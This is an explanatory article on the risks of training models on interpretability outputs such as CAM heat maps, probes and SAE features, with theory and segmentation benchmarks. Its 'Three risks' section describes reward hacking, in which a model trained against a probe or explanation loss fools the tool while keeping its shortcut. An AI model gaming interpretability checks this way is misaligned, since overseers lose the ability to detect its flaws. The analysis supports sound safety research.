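# Risks of reusing interpretability outputs as training signals for other systems

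## What gets reused as a training signal, and how errors could travel

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained machine-learning models and which parts of an input their outputs depend on. Its tools produce heat maps over images, numerical scores for concepts such as "this claim is false", and labels for recurring patterns of internal activity. Researchers built these tools so that people could inspect models, but they now also use the results as training signals for other models or later versions of the same one. Mistakes in the original model, or in the tool used to inspect it, can then pass into the model being trained.

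An image classifier can learn to recognize boats by the water around them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, which condenses hand-designed measurements of small image patches into a list of numbers and applies a linear model to it. Average precision on boats was 77 percent for the network and 71 percent for the older model. The network's heat map was bright along the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector model's was bright along the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for "boat", while the Fisher vector model found strong evidence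 against it and answered "aeroplane". The Fisher vector model was using water as a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

The heat map worked for inspection because anyone who looked at it could see what was wrong. But suppose an engineer needs a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, and has no hand-drawn outlines of boats. The engineer trains the model on the bright part of the map as if it were the outline. Although the map described the classifier correctly, it is wrong as an outline of a boat, so the new model learns to label water as boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not reuse their heat maps this way, but others routinely do, usually with a different kind of heat map. *Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured how much water such methods mislabel as boat.

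### Heat maps, probes and features

An attribution is a score for each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, that says how much it contributed to a model's output. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heat map over an image. (Computer-vision papers, including that of Lee and colleagues, also use the phrase for the output of a salient-object detector, a model that learns to outline prominent objects. That is a different thing.)

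The simplest saliency map uses input gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b for an image I. There the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score, and the weights of that approximation are the derivative of the score with respect to the image:

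w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of w across the three color channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

Class activation maps (CAMs) answer a slightly different question, namely where in the image the score came from. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks whose last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids f₁, f₂ and so on, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. The network adds up each grid over all positions (x, y), multiplies the total for grid k by a weight wₖ for the class, and sums the results to get the class score S. Reversing the order of the two sums gives the map:

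M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), and the sum of M(x, y) over all positions equals S

Each value of M is thus the share of the score that one position supplied. Some of the grids had only 14 × 14 cells, so the map needs enlarging to fit the image. Grad-CAM, a later variant, works on more kinds of network. It replaces wₖ with the average gradient of the class score with respect to grid k and discards negative values, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

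Neither formula refers to objects. M is large wherever the image raises the class score, so if water raises the score, the map highlights water. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect to see, from faithfulness (or fidelity), which is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. For the Fisher vector model, a map that highlights water is faithful but implausible. A map that outlined the boat would match people's expectations but misrepresent the model, and not every saliency method passes tests of faithfulness. Faithfulness doesn't prevent errors when a map is reused as an outline, because a more faithful map of a flawed classifier reproduces the flaw more exactly.

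For language models, the usual tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a linear probe, f(h) = σ(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are values the probe learns from labeled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe that does well on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the representation and seeing whether behavior changes too, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards*.

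Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an encoder that turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder that approximates x as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training penalizes poor reconstruction and having many active entries in f, so that only a few are active at once. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, called an SAE feature, and many of these features match a recognizable concept. *LangFIR* (2026) lists syntactic patterns and signals for recognizing named entities among the examples. After training, a person or another language model names the concept by looking at the texts that activate the feature and guessing what they have in common.

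### Four routes into training

Each route involves a teacher model, whose outputs or internals supply the training signal, and a student model, which trains on that signal.

The oldest route turns maps into pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces and that training treats as if a person had given them. In weakly supervised segmentation, the teacher is an image classifier trained only on labels for whole images, such as "boat". Engineers compute its CAM, keep the area above some threshold, often refine the edges, and train a segmentation network on the resulting pseudo-mask. Simonyan and colleagues had already turned their gradient maps into object masks in 2013, though they trained no second model on them. CAMs were still the usual source of pseudo-masks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*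 (2025), which studies images of smoke and still lists co-occurring background among the main difficulties. Benchmarks score such masks by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area, or by its average over classes (mIoU). Teacher and student are normally separate networks, but *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes one method in which a network trains on masks made from its own activations.

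Attribution maps can also serve as targets for the student's explanations. Explanation-guided training minimizes task loss + λ × explanation loss. The explanation loss pushes the model's attributions toward regions marked as relevant, or away from regions marked as irrelevant, and λ sets its weight. Usually a person marks the regions, so there is no teacher model. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses human marks but also proposes a version without them. That version trains one model, records the input features where its gradients are largest, and penalizes the next model for relying on those features, repeating until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. The teacher and student are therefore successive models of the same design. *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2023) uses a separate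 teacher, trained on a small clean set of X-rays. The student trains on X-rays with misleading text tags and is penalized for internal activations wherever the teacher's saliency is low. This works if the teacher ignores the tags, but if the teacher also ignores a real sign of disease, the student is penalized for responding to that sign.

A third use is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, each output is given a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Prasad and colleagues wanted a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to retract or correct its own false claims. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade attempts at this, trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate the grades, and used the probes' scores as part of the reward. The teacher was a frozen copy of Gemma and the student began as another copy, although the method also allows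 a different model as teacher. Because the probes were trained to imitate Gemini's grades, errors in those grades could also reach the student. A probe or SAE score can also adjust an existing reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the reward r with r′ = r − λs, where s is the score for an unwanted concept such as flattery; reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. Galatolo and Beloucif instead used a probe to choose training data. They fitted it on at most 500 pairs of answers with known human preferences, used it to pick the better answer in up to 50,000 further pairs, and trained the same language model on those choices, so the teacher and student were one model.

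Finally, internal scores can determine which text a student learns from. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) sought to train language models that know little about medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used SAE features to label individual tokens (words or fragments of words) as medical or not, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over a large body of text. They then trained new models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on that text, with the flagged tokens hidden or left out of the loss. These students were trained from scratch and shared no weights with the teacher. When developers filter data for an existing model, the scores can come from that model itself. With filtering, an error removes harmless text from training or lets through text that the filter should have caught, rather than giving the student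 a wrong answer to copy.

### Three risks

The most obvious risk is that the student model inherits an error. Lee and colleagues anticipated this in their own method, which took extra guidance from a salient-object detector. The detector was trained on different images and tended to overlook some objects, such as small people near a train. Without a countermeasure, they wrote, "the same error may propagate to our model". Scattered mistakes can cancel out over many examples, but a consistent mistake, such as labeling the water beneath nearly every boat as part of the boat, does not.

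Error laundering is the loss of an error's visible origin when people store a model's output and use it as ordinary training or test data. A viewer can spot a bright patch of water on a heat map and object, but once someone has thresholded the map and saved it as a mask, it has the same format as a mask drawn by hand. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe matched the human choice in 57 to 62 percent of pairs on HH-RLHF, a common preference dataset. Human annotators agree with each other about 63 percent of the time, so the probe may be about as good as the data allow. Still, around four in ten of its labels differ from the recorded human ones, and a file of 50,000 of them would look like any other preference dataset. Test data can have the same problem. Rathi and Radford used their SAE-based labeling to clean the texts on which they measured medical and non-medical ability, so a blind spot in the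 labels could affect both the filter and that measurement of its success. Their separate tests on medical exam questions are a useful safeguard.

The remaining risk is that training on an interpretability tool's output makes the tool itself less reliable. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. A model trained with an explanation loss can lower that loss by giving up the shortcut, or by keeping the shortcut and changing its heat map. A model rewarded by a truthfulness probe can write truer text, or text that the probe misreads. Bhalla and colleagues note that models across many training methods exploit accidental patterns in stand-in rewards, which is known as reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe on existing features leaves less room for this than a large reward model. That is a reason to expect less gaming,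 but not a guarantee. If the gaming succeeds, the training run fails and the developer can no longer rely on the tool to detect the problem. For example, a heat map that once showed a boat classifier relying on water would now highlight the boat, even though the classifier still relies on water.

These risks can occur separately. A student model can inherit an error even when everyone knows its source. Careful records would prevent laundering but would not make the labels more accurate. A probe that is nearly perfect at first has little error to pass on, but it can still fail once a model is trained against it. The risks therefore need different remedies, and evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about another.

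### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Some errors can be proved unavoidable under stated assumptions. Choe and colleagues imagine pictures made of patches, each showing one thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. They score each patch by the exact probability that a picture containing it is labeled "duck". If water accompanies ducks more reliably than visible feet do, water scores higher than feet, and any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Even a perfect classifier then produces a wrong mask. The proof does not establish how common such cases are.

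Benchmarks measure the accuracy of segmentation masks by comparing them with outlines drawn by people. They are less useful for finding the cause of an error. A segmentation network that labels water as boat may have copied the error from its teacher, or it may have learned the association from its own training photographs, which also show boats on water.

Controlled experiments can separate such explanations because the researchers plant the shortcut themselves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds. As a cue, they used a colored square, the background or a color cast, which agreed with the correct label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of training images. At test time they assigned the cue at random and used the drop in accuracy to measure how much a model had relied on it. Training on attributions mostly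 made the explanations more plausible and changed the model's reliance on the shortcut less consistently. A limitation of this controlled setup is that it used small images and artificial cues.

Studies of language models come closer to the systems people use, but they rarely have a planted cue or a hand-drawn outline to check against, and they often use another language model as the judge. Galatolo and Beloucif, for example, had Qwen 2.5 14B pick the better answer. Such studies can show that a training signal changed the measured behavior, but checking whether the model's internals still mean what they meant before training requires a separate measurement.

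## Theory: when a student model repeats its teacher's errors

One theoretical result shows when heat maps from even a perfect classifier produce wrong pseudo-labels. A larger body of work on teacher and student models examines whether a student trained on wrong labels will repeat the errors.

### When a perfect classifier gives the wrong outline

Choe and colleagues turn their duck example into a general condition. Let M be the cue that a patch shows, such as a duck's head or water. T(M) is 1 if the cue belongs to the object and 0 if it belongs to the background, and Y is 1 if the picture carries the label "duck". The patch's score is s(M) = p(Y = 1 | M), and an engineer keeps every patch with s(M) ≥ τ for some threshold τ. Their Lemma 3.1 holds that some τ recovers the object exactly if and only if

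p(Y = 1 | M_fg) ≥ p(Y = 1 | M_bg) for every foreground cue M_fg and background cue M_bg

In words, every part of the object must predict the class at least as well as everything in the background does.

The proof is short. If the weakest foreground cue scores higher than the strongest background cue, a threshold between the two scores separates object from background. If some background cue scores higher than some foreground cue, any threshold low enough to keep the foreground cue also keeps the background one. (An exact tie would also defeat the threshold, but Choe and colleagues assume that ties do not occur.)

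If, for example, p(duck | head) is close to 1, p(duck | water) is 0.80 and p(duck | feet) is 0.67, a threshold above 0.80 keeps only the head in the mask. A threshold between 0.67 and 0.80 also keeps the water, and one below 0.67 keeps all three. No threshold keeps the head and feet without the water, so the engineer has to choose between a mask that leaves out part of the duck and one that includes part of the lake. Both are familiar faults of class activation maps.

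Webbed feet score lower than water here because a larger share of their patches comes from pictures without ducks. Suppose the data contain 1,000 patches of water, 800 of them from duck pictures, and 30 patches of webbed feet, 20 from duck pictures and 10 from goose pictures. Then p(duck | water) is 0.80 and p(duck | feet) is 0.67. Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs in which ducks' feet take up far less space than water, but rarity alone would not cause it. If webbed feet appeared only in duck pictures, p(duck | feet) would be 1 however few there were.

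Collecting more pictures of the same kind does not help, because doubling every count leaves the ratios unchanged. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the mix of pictures instead. In this example, adding more than 200 patches of water from pictures without ducks or webbed feet would lower p(duck | water) to below 0.67. Adding enough pictures of ducks standing on dry land with their feet visible would also work, because it would raise p(duck | feet) above 0.80.

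Real CAMs only approximate these scores. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the work, describes a CAM network as a patch classifier that averages its patch scores and learns from the label of the whole picture. That training doesn't indicate which patches contain the duck. The network's score for a patch can also depend on what surrounds it, whereas the lemma gives each patch a single cue and a fixed score. The lemma applies only to methods that threshold this score. Choe and colleagues conclude more broadly that no method trained on image labels alone can get such cases right, and they re-evaluated existing methods on that basis. Their proof doesn't cover methods that add other information, such as color edges or the output of a separate object detector.

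### Random and systematic label errors

A wrong pseudo-label doesn't always produce a wrong student. Suppose that chance flips each pixel's label with probability 0.3, independently of everything else. Boat pixels then carry the label "boat" 70 percent of the time and other pixels carry it 30 percent of the time. A student that fits these labels as well as possible predicts 0.7 for boat pixels and 0.3 for the rest, and a cutoff of 0.5 recovers the truth. For a flip rate ρ and a true label y of 0 or 1, the average label is

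ρ + (1 − 2ρ)y

The gap between the two classes shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.4 here. The student needs more examples to detect the smaller gap, but the correct label stays in the majority as long as ρ is below one half.

Now suppose the teacher labels water as boat in 80 percent of the images that contain water. If nothing in the images distinguishes the mislabeled ones from the rest, the student's best prediction for any water pixel is an 80 percent probability of boat. It therefore labels all water as boat, and the error rate rises from 80 to 100 percent. If the student can distinguish the mislabeled images, it reproduces the error at the original rate. Training on more of the teacher's labels makes the student more confident in the wrong label.

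The overall error rate does not reveal this. If water covers a tenth of all pixels and every other label is correct, only 8 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 30 percent in the random case.

In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) tested the difference between random and consistent errors on brain scans. They trained four kinds of network to outline tumors, using training outlines they had deliberately damaged. They scored the results by Dice, a measure of overlap similar to IoU. Random warping had no measurable effect when mild and lowered the score by 4 to 6 percent when unrealistically strong. Shifting every outline by the same five pixels lowered it by about 10 percent. A constant shift of 30 pixels lowered it by about 53 percent for three of the networks and by 27 percent for the fourth, which also learned to translate between healthy and diseased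 scans.

Vorontsov and Kadoury also found that cutting off the left side of every tumor outline, about half its area, lowered the score by only 5 to 8 percent, even though the error was completely consistent. They do not explain this, but a plausible reason is that the left half of a tumor looks much like the right half, so a network can't easily learn to leave it out. By contrast, a convolutional network can easily move an outline five pixels sideways. If so, consistency matters because it makes an error learnable, and a consistent error does less harm when the student has trouble learning it.

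But their random condition was milder than training on stored pseudo-labels. They drew a new warp each time the network saw an image, so the errors could average out over repeated views of the same tumor, whereas a saved mask has the same mistake at every pass. Independent pixel flips are also unrealistic. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) notes that mask errors cluster, usually near object boundaries, so neighboring pixels tend to be wrong together. The 30 percent example therefore illustrates the principle but does not estimate how much error a segmentation student can tolerate.

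*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) also reports that systematic errors did more damage than random ones in heart ultrasound, although networks again coped fairly well with incomplete outlines. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that models trained on problems with numerical answers still performed well when random numbers of the same length replaced up to 80 percent of the answers. This is possible because random wrong answers rarely match one another, so the correct answer remains the most common one. Answers generated by an earlier version of the model did more harm than random ones at similar accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise concludes that the structure of an error in rewards matters more than its rate.

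### How students correct weak teachers

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a trained teacher model is a fixed function of its input, so whether it labels a given input correctly is not a matter of chance. Yet students sometimes outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the best-known example, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023): a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

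Lang and colleagues distinguish two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on inputs the teacher didn't label. They use a deliberately crude teacher for movie reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label otherwise.

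A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule by giving weight only to those two words. It then repeats every one of the teacher's errors and has no basis for labeling reviews that contain neither word. A student that works from a pretrained representation of the whole review may have difficulty copying the rule, because to label a very positive review negative for containing "horrible", it would also have to mislabel similar reviews that the teacher got right.

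Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. They require the teacher to be right more than half the time within each class. They also need a notion of neighboring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same review, and a student that usually gives neighbors the same label. Finally, correctly labeled inputs must have enough neighbors among the mislabeled ones, a property called expansion. A number c measures it, with larger values meaning that correct labels reach more of the mislabeled inputs. For a student that fits the teacher's labels well enough, its true error on a class is at most

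[2α / (1 − 2α)] × r + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the teacher's error rate on that class, d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and r is the share of inputs on which the student's label changes between neighbors. If r and c are both zero, the bound is d + α, which allows for the student adding its own mistakes to the teacher's. As c grows, the bound can fall below α. The student can correct the teacher only by disagreeing with it, since a student that agreed with every label would have the same error rate as the teacher.

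In their experiment on IMDb reviews, the word rule mislabeled 11 percent of the negative reviews it covered. In the worst of five training runs, the student disagreed with the rule on 12 percent of these reviews and was wrong on only 4 percent. Measured expansion was high for negative reviews, at 0.85, but only 0.50 for positive ones. The rule mislabeled 33 percent of the positive reviews it covered, and the student's worst run mislabeled 35 percent. The student therefore improved on its teacher for negative reviews but not for positive ones. On reviews the rule did not cover, the student mislabeled 16 percent of the negative ones and 29 percent of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

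The expansion figures come from a search that may miss the worst case, and GPT-4 generated some of the paraphrases. The bound gives conditions that guarantee correction, but correction might still happen when those conditions aren't met.

### Which errors the student inherits

Later theory describes more ways for a student to gain an advantage over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists greater capacity, different regularization (penalties that favor simpler solutions) and stopping training early. It adds a case in which teacher and student have equal capacity, but the student sees too few labeled inputs to reproduce the teacher exactly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that a student can filter out part of its teacher's noise by stopping training early. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random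 Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyzed two-layer networks whose first layer is random. They found cases where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's about a hundredfold. This result is for one simple family of target functions.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simpler student, one that fits a linear function of fixed features by minimizing squared error on unlimited data. Write the teacher's output as f + e, where f is the truth and e is the teacher's error. Split each into a part that the student's features can represent, f_in and e_in, and a remainder that they cannot, f_out and e_out. With ‖·‖² for the mean square,

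teacher's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖f_out‖²

The student inherits all of e_in and none of e_out, but it misses f_out, the part of the truth that its features can't express. It is more accurate than the teacher only when e_out is larger than f_out. The teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the student's. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the students' errors are 3 and 6.

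*Pseudo2Real* (2025) gives an example from speech recognition in which a teacher model transcribed "said" as "side" in accented speech. A student trained on the teacher's transcripts made the same mistake on new recordings. The student could learn when to write the wrong word because the accent was present in its input audio.

Whether a student inherits its teacher's lasting error depends on both models. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, studied kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to known examples, with a teacher whose bias does not shrink and a student that sees a different mix of inputs. They proved that a student matching such a teacher can keep a constant error however much data it gets. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, found settings in which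 the student improves at the best possible rate even though its teacher's error does not fall with more data. These results do not conflict, because they concern different combinations of teacher, student and training data. Yamamoto and Wainwright also propose a remedy in which the teacher estimates the student's mistakes instead of supplying its own answers. This requires some examples with true labels, and an engineer who has only image labels has no true labels for individual pixels.

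Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied shortcuts using data in which a minority of examples break the usual link between label and background, such as a water bird photographed on land. They proved that with enough pseudo-labels, the student outperforms its teacher whenever the minority makes up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited pseudo-labels. Their tests on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher was trained on unbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced the student's advantage over the teacher.

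This is the most encouraging result for pipelines with shortcuts, but it assumes that both models have features good enough to express the correct answer. The teacher's errors then come only from having too few labeled examples and would disappear with more. This assumption matters for heat maps because more examples would not always fix them. In the duck example, the mask is wrong even though the teacher has already learned the exact probabilities.

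The training objective also affects how strongly a student learns its teacher's errors. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) compares two ways of using a teacher's transcripts in speech recognition. If the transcript is a target, training pushes the student toward a wrong word every time it occurs. If the transcript only determines a reward for the student's own attempts, training reinforces the wrong word only when one of those attempts contains it, so the pressure toward an error is proportional to p, the chance that the student makes the same mistake unprompted. Using transcripts as rewards therefore helps when teacher and student make different mistakes, but gives much less protection when the student already shares the teacher's error.

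### Whether heat maps and probes meet the conditions

Almost none of the conditions for correction hold for the water beneath a boat. Segmentation networks can easily recognize water, so a student can represent this error. The neighbors of a mislabeled patch of water are mostly other patches of water, and if the teacher marks water as boat 80 percent of the time, most of those neighbors are mislabeled too. A student that treats similar patches alike will then extend the wrong label to the rest, even though the same consistency helped Lang and colleagues' student correct the labels on movie reviews.

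A student is more likely to correct some other faults in heat maps. A CAM computed on a grid of 14 × 14 cells has rough edges, and where they miss the true outline depends partly on how the boat lines up with the grid. A student can't easily predict that from the image, so it may average the errors out. It may also fill in a missing stretch of hull that resembles hull labeled correctly in other pictures, as the networks trained on half-outlined tumors seem to have done. A duck's feet are harder to recover because they look unlike the rest of the duck. If the maps consistently leave them out, the student learns that feet are background.

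Together, these results suggest that a student trained on heat maps could produce cleaner masks than its teacher and still include the water. Its average overlap with hand-drawn outlines would rise even though it still relied fully on the teacher's shortcut. This remains a prediction for heat maps, because Lang and colleagues tested their theory on text and Liu and colleagues tested theirs on image classification.

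Training only on the most confident labels, a common precaution, would not reliably help. In the duck example, water scores 0.80 and feet 0.67, so a stricter cutoff removes the feet before the water. Liu and colleagues instead selected examples by the student's own confidence and retrained the student with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. But their student had features that could separate the object from its background, and its labels were often right about both. A student that has learned to call water "boat" may be just as confident about the water as about the boat.

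For language models, the risk of repeating a teacher's errors depends on how closely teacher and student are related. A linear classifier trained on a linear probe's labels, using the same activations, can represent the probe exactly and with enough data will copy it, errors included. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes the activations, so Li and Cai's formula no longer applies, but a student that starts as a copy of the probed model still begins with every feature the probe used. Experiments have also found that a student sharing its teacher's initial weights can acquire hidden traits from seemingly unrelated outputs, which these theories of label error do not cover.

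An engineer can't determine from unlabeled data alone whether training on a teacher's labels will reduce or increase error. Li and Cai describe two possible truths consistent with exactly the same teacher outputs and the same trained students. Under one, training on a given teacher's labels reduces squared error by 3, and under the other, it increases the error by 1. Without true labels, any method's choice between the two can only be a guess, and for at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. Some true labels are therefore necessary, although perhaps not many. When choosing among several teachers, the number required depends on how many teachers there are and how their errors relate, rather than on the size of the student's representation. For a segmentation model, those labels would be outlines drawn by people, including some for boats on water.

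## Benchmark evidence from object localization and segmentation

Researchers in weakly supervised segmentation have trained networks on heat maps for about a decade. Their benchmark results give the accuracy of the resulting masks, and a few also measure how much water the masks mislabel as boat.

### From image labels to masks

Most of this work uses PASCAL VOC 2012, which covers 20 kinds of object plus background. Researchers usually enlarge its training set from 1,464 to 10,582 images. Methods that rely on image labels receive a list of the objects in each training image, such as "boat, person", but no outlines.

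The pipeline begins with a classifier that learns to predict these lists. For each training image, engineers then compute a CAM for every class on the list and combine the maps into one mask. Yang, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Co-training with Swapping Assignments for Semantic Segmentation*, state the usual rule, where M_c is the map for class c and ξ is a threshold:

label at (x, y) = the class c with the highest M_c(x, y), if that value is at least ξ; otherwise background

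The edges of such a mask are rough, so most methods refine them. A conditional random field (CRF) adjusts the labels so that nearby pixels of similar color tend to have the same label. AffinityNet trains another network to predict which neighboring pixels belong together, then spreads labels between them. Finally, a segmentation network trains on the masks. *Region-CAM* (2025) still describes activation maps as the source of labels for this step.

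In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, Zhang and Hsu found that choosing the best threshold for each image of industrial smoke gave an IoU of 57.2 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for a fixed threshold. Finding the best thresholds requires the true outlines, but the gain was larger than that from any refinement method they tried.

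Refinement relies mainly on color and position, so it can sharpen a region's edge but can't determine whether the region is the right object. If a map highlights a patch of water, a CRF may extend the label to the shoreline. Zhang and Hsu warn that refinement amplifies such errors, which in their images involve chimneys.

### Measuring the water in boat masks

To measure how much water boat masks contain, Lee and colleagues needed outlines of the water as well as the boats. They took these from PASCAL-Context, a dataset that labels whole scenes. For an object class c and a background k that often appears with it, they defined the confusion ratio as

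m = FP / TP

Here FP is the number of pixels of k that a method labels as c, and TP is the number of pixels of c that it labels correctly. A ratio of 0.74 for boats and water means the method labels 74 pixels of water as boat for every 100 pixels of boat it labels correctly.

They compared their method with plain CAM and three others. SEAM trains a classifier to produce consistent maps for altered versions of the same image. ICD learns to separate object from background within each class, and SGAN uses a salient-object detector.

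| Method | Boat with water | Train with railroad | Train with platform | Mask mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 48.0 |
| SEAM | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 55.4 |
| ICD | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 59.9 |
| SGAN | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 62.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 69.4 |

The mIoU figures are for masks without further refinement. The ICD and SGAN figures exclude low-confidence pixels, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

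SEAM's boat masks contained more water than boat, with a confusion ratio of 1.13. Even if the masks covered every boat completely and included no other background, that ratio would limit the IoU for boats to 1 / (1 + 1.13), or 47 percent. The measured IoU was 30.7 percent.

SEAM did worse than plain CAM here because it was designed to produce maps that cover the whole object. Plain CAM highlights only the parts of a picture that are most distinctive for the class, so it misses much of the boat. Lee and colleagues point out that it also leaves out background that is less distinctive. Training that spreads the map outward picks up more of the boat and more of this background, because an image label doesn't show where the boat ends. Lowering the threshold in the duck example has the same effect.

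SEAM's masks were better than plain CAM's on average, with an mIoU 7.4 points higher, but the IoU for trains beside railroads fell from 52.9 to 48.6 percent. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen SEAM and ended up with more railroad in the train masks. The average covers 21 classes, and most objects don't appear with one background as reliably as boats appear with water.

A low confusion ratio does not by itself show that a method segments an object well. Lee and colleagues' method and SGAN had the same ratio for boats and water, but the IoU for boats was 55.0 percent with Lee and colleagues' method and 42.3 percent with SGAN. SGAN labeled little of the water as boat, but it missed more of the boat itself.

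### Adding a second teacher

Lee and colleagues kept water out of their masks by adding a salient-object detector as a second teacher. Their classifier has an extra class for background, so it produces a background map B as well as maps for the objects. Adding up the object maps gives a foreground map F. The method estimates what the detector should see as

Ŝ = ½F + ½(1 − B)

Training then reduces both the usual classification loss and the average squared difference between Ŝ and the detector's actual output. The detector normally treats water as background, so a boat map that spreads over the water increases the loss.

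The detector had learned from hand-drawn outlines of other images, so the method used pixel labels indirectly. Lee and colleagues also tried a detector trained without human labels. With that detector, the final segmentation network's mIoU on validation images fell from 71.0 to 68.8 percent, still higher than that of any earlier method in their comparison.

But besides small people near trains, the detector also tended to miss sofas, chairs and dining tables. A classifier trained to match the detector would learn to treat these objects as background. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues calculated what share of each object's map fell inside the region the detector had marked. If the share was above 40 percent, they counted the map as foreground. Otherwise they assumed that the detector had missed the object and grouped its map with the background, so that the classifier could highlight the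 object without a penalty.

They tested four versions of this step by the mIoU of the resulting masks:

- 66.1 percent with no map selection
- 66.5 percent with every object map in the foreground
- 67.9 percent with a few classes, such as sofas, moved to the background by hand
- 69.4 percent with the overlap rule

The second version takes the detector at its word and gains only 0.4 points. The other 2.9 points came from allowing for its omissions.

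The overlap rule works when the two teachers make different mistakes. A boat map that covered mostly water would also overlap little with the detector's region. The rule would then treat the mismatch as the detector's error and leave the water in the map. The low confusion ratio suggests this seldom happened on PASCAL, where most boat maps must have included enough of the boat to pass the test.

### How much the segmentation network corrects

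The segmentation network is the student in this pipeline, so comparing its output with the masks should show how much error it inherits. The published scores make this difficult, because researchers usually score the masks on training images and the network on validation images it has never seen. A network loses some accuracy on new images even when its training labels are perfect. Scores also vary with the network's design. Lee and colleagues' masks scored 69.4 percent, while the networks trained on them scored 66.6 or 71.0 percent.

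A fairer test compares the student with a similar network trained on human outlines. Colamonaco, Florea and Maene (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization*, report the figures needed for this comparison for masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained model that outlines whatever a point, box or other prompt indicates. They also fine-tuned SAM to obey logical rules, for example that every row and column of a tight bounding box must contain part of the object. Yang and colleagues provide similar figures for masks made from CAMs.

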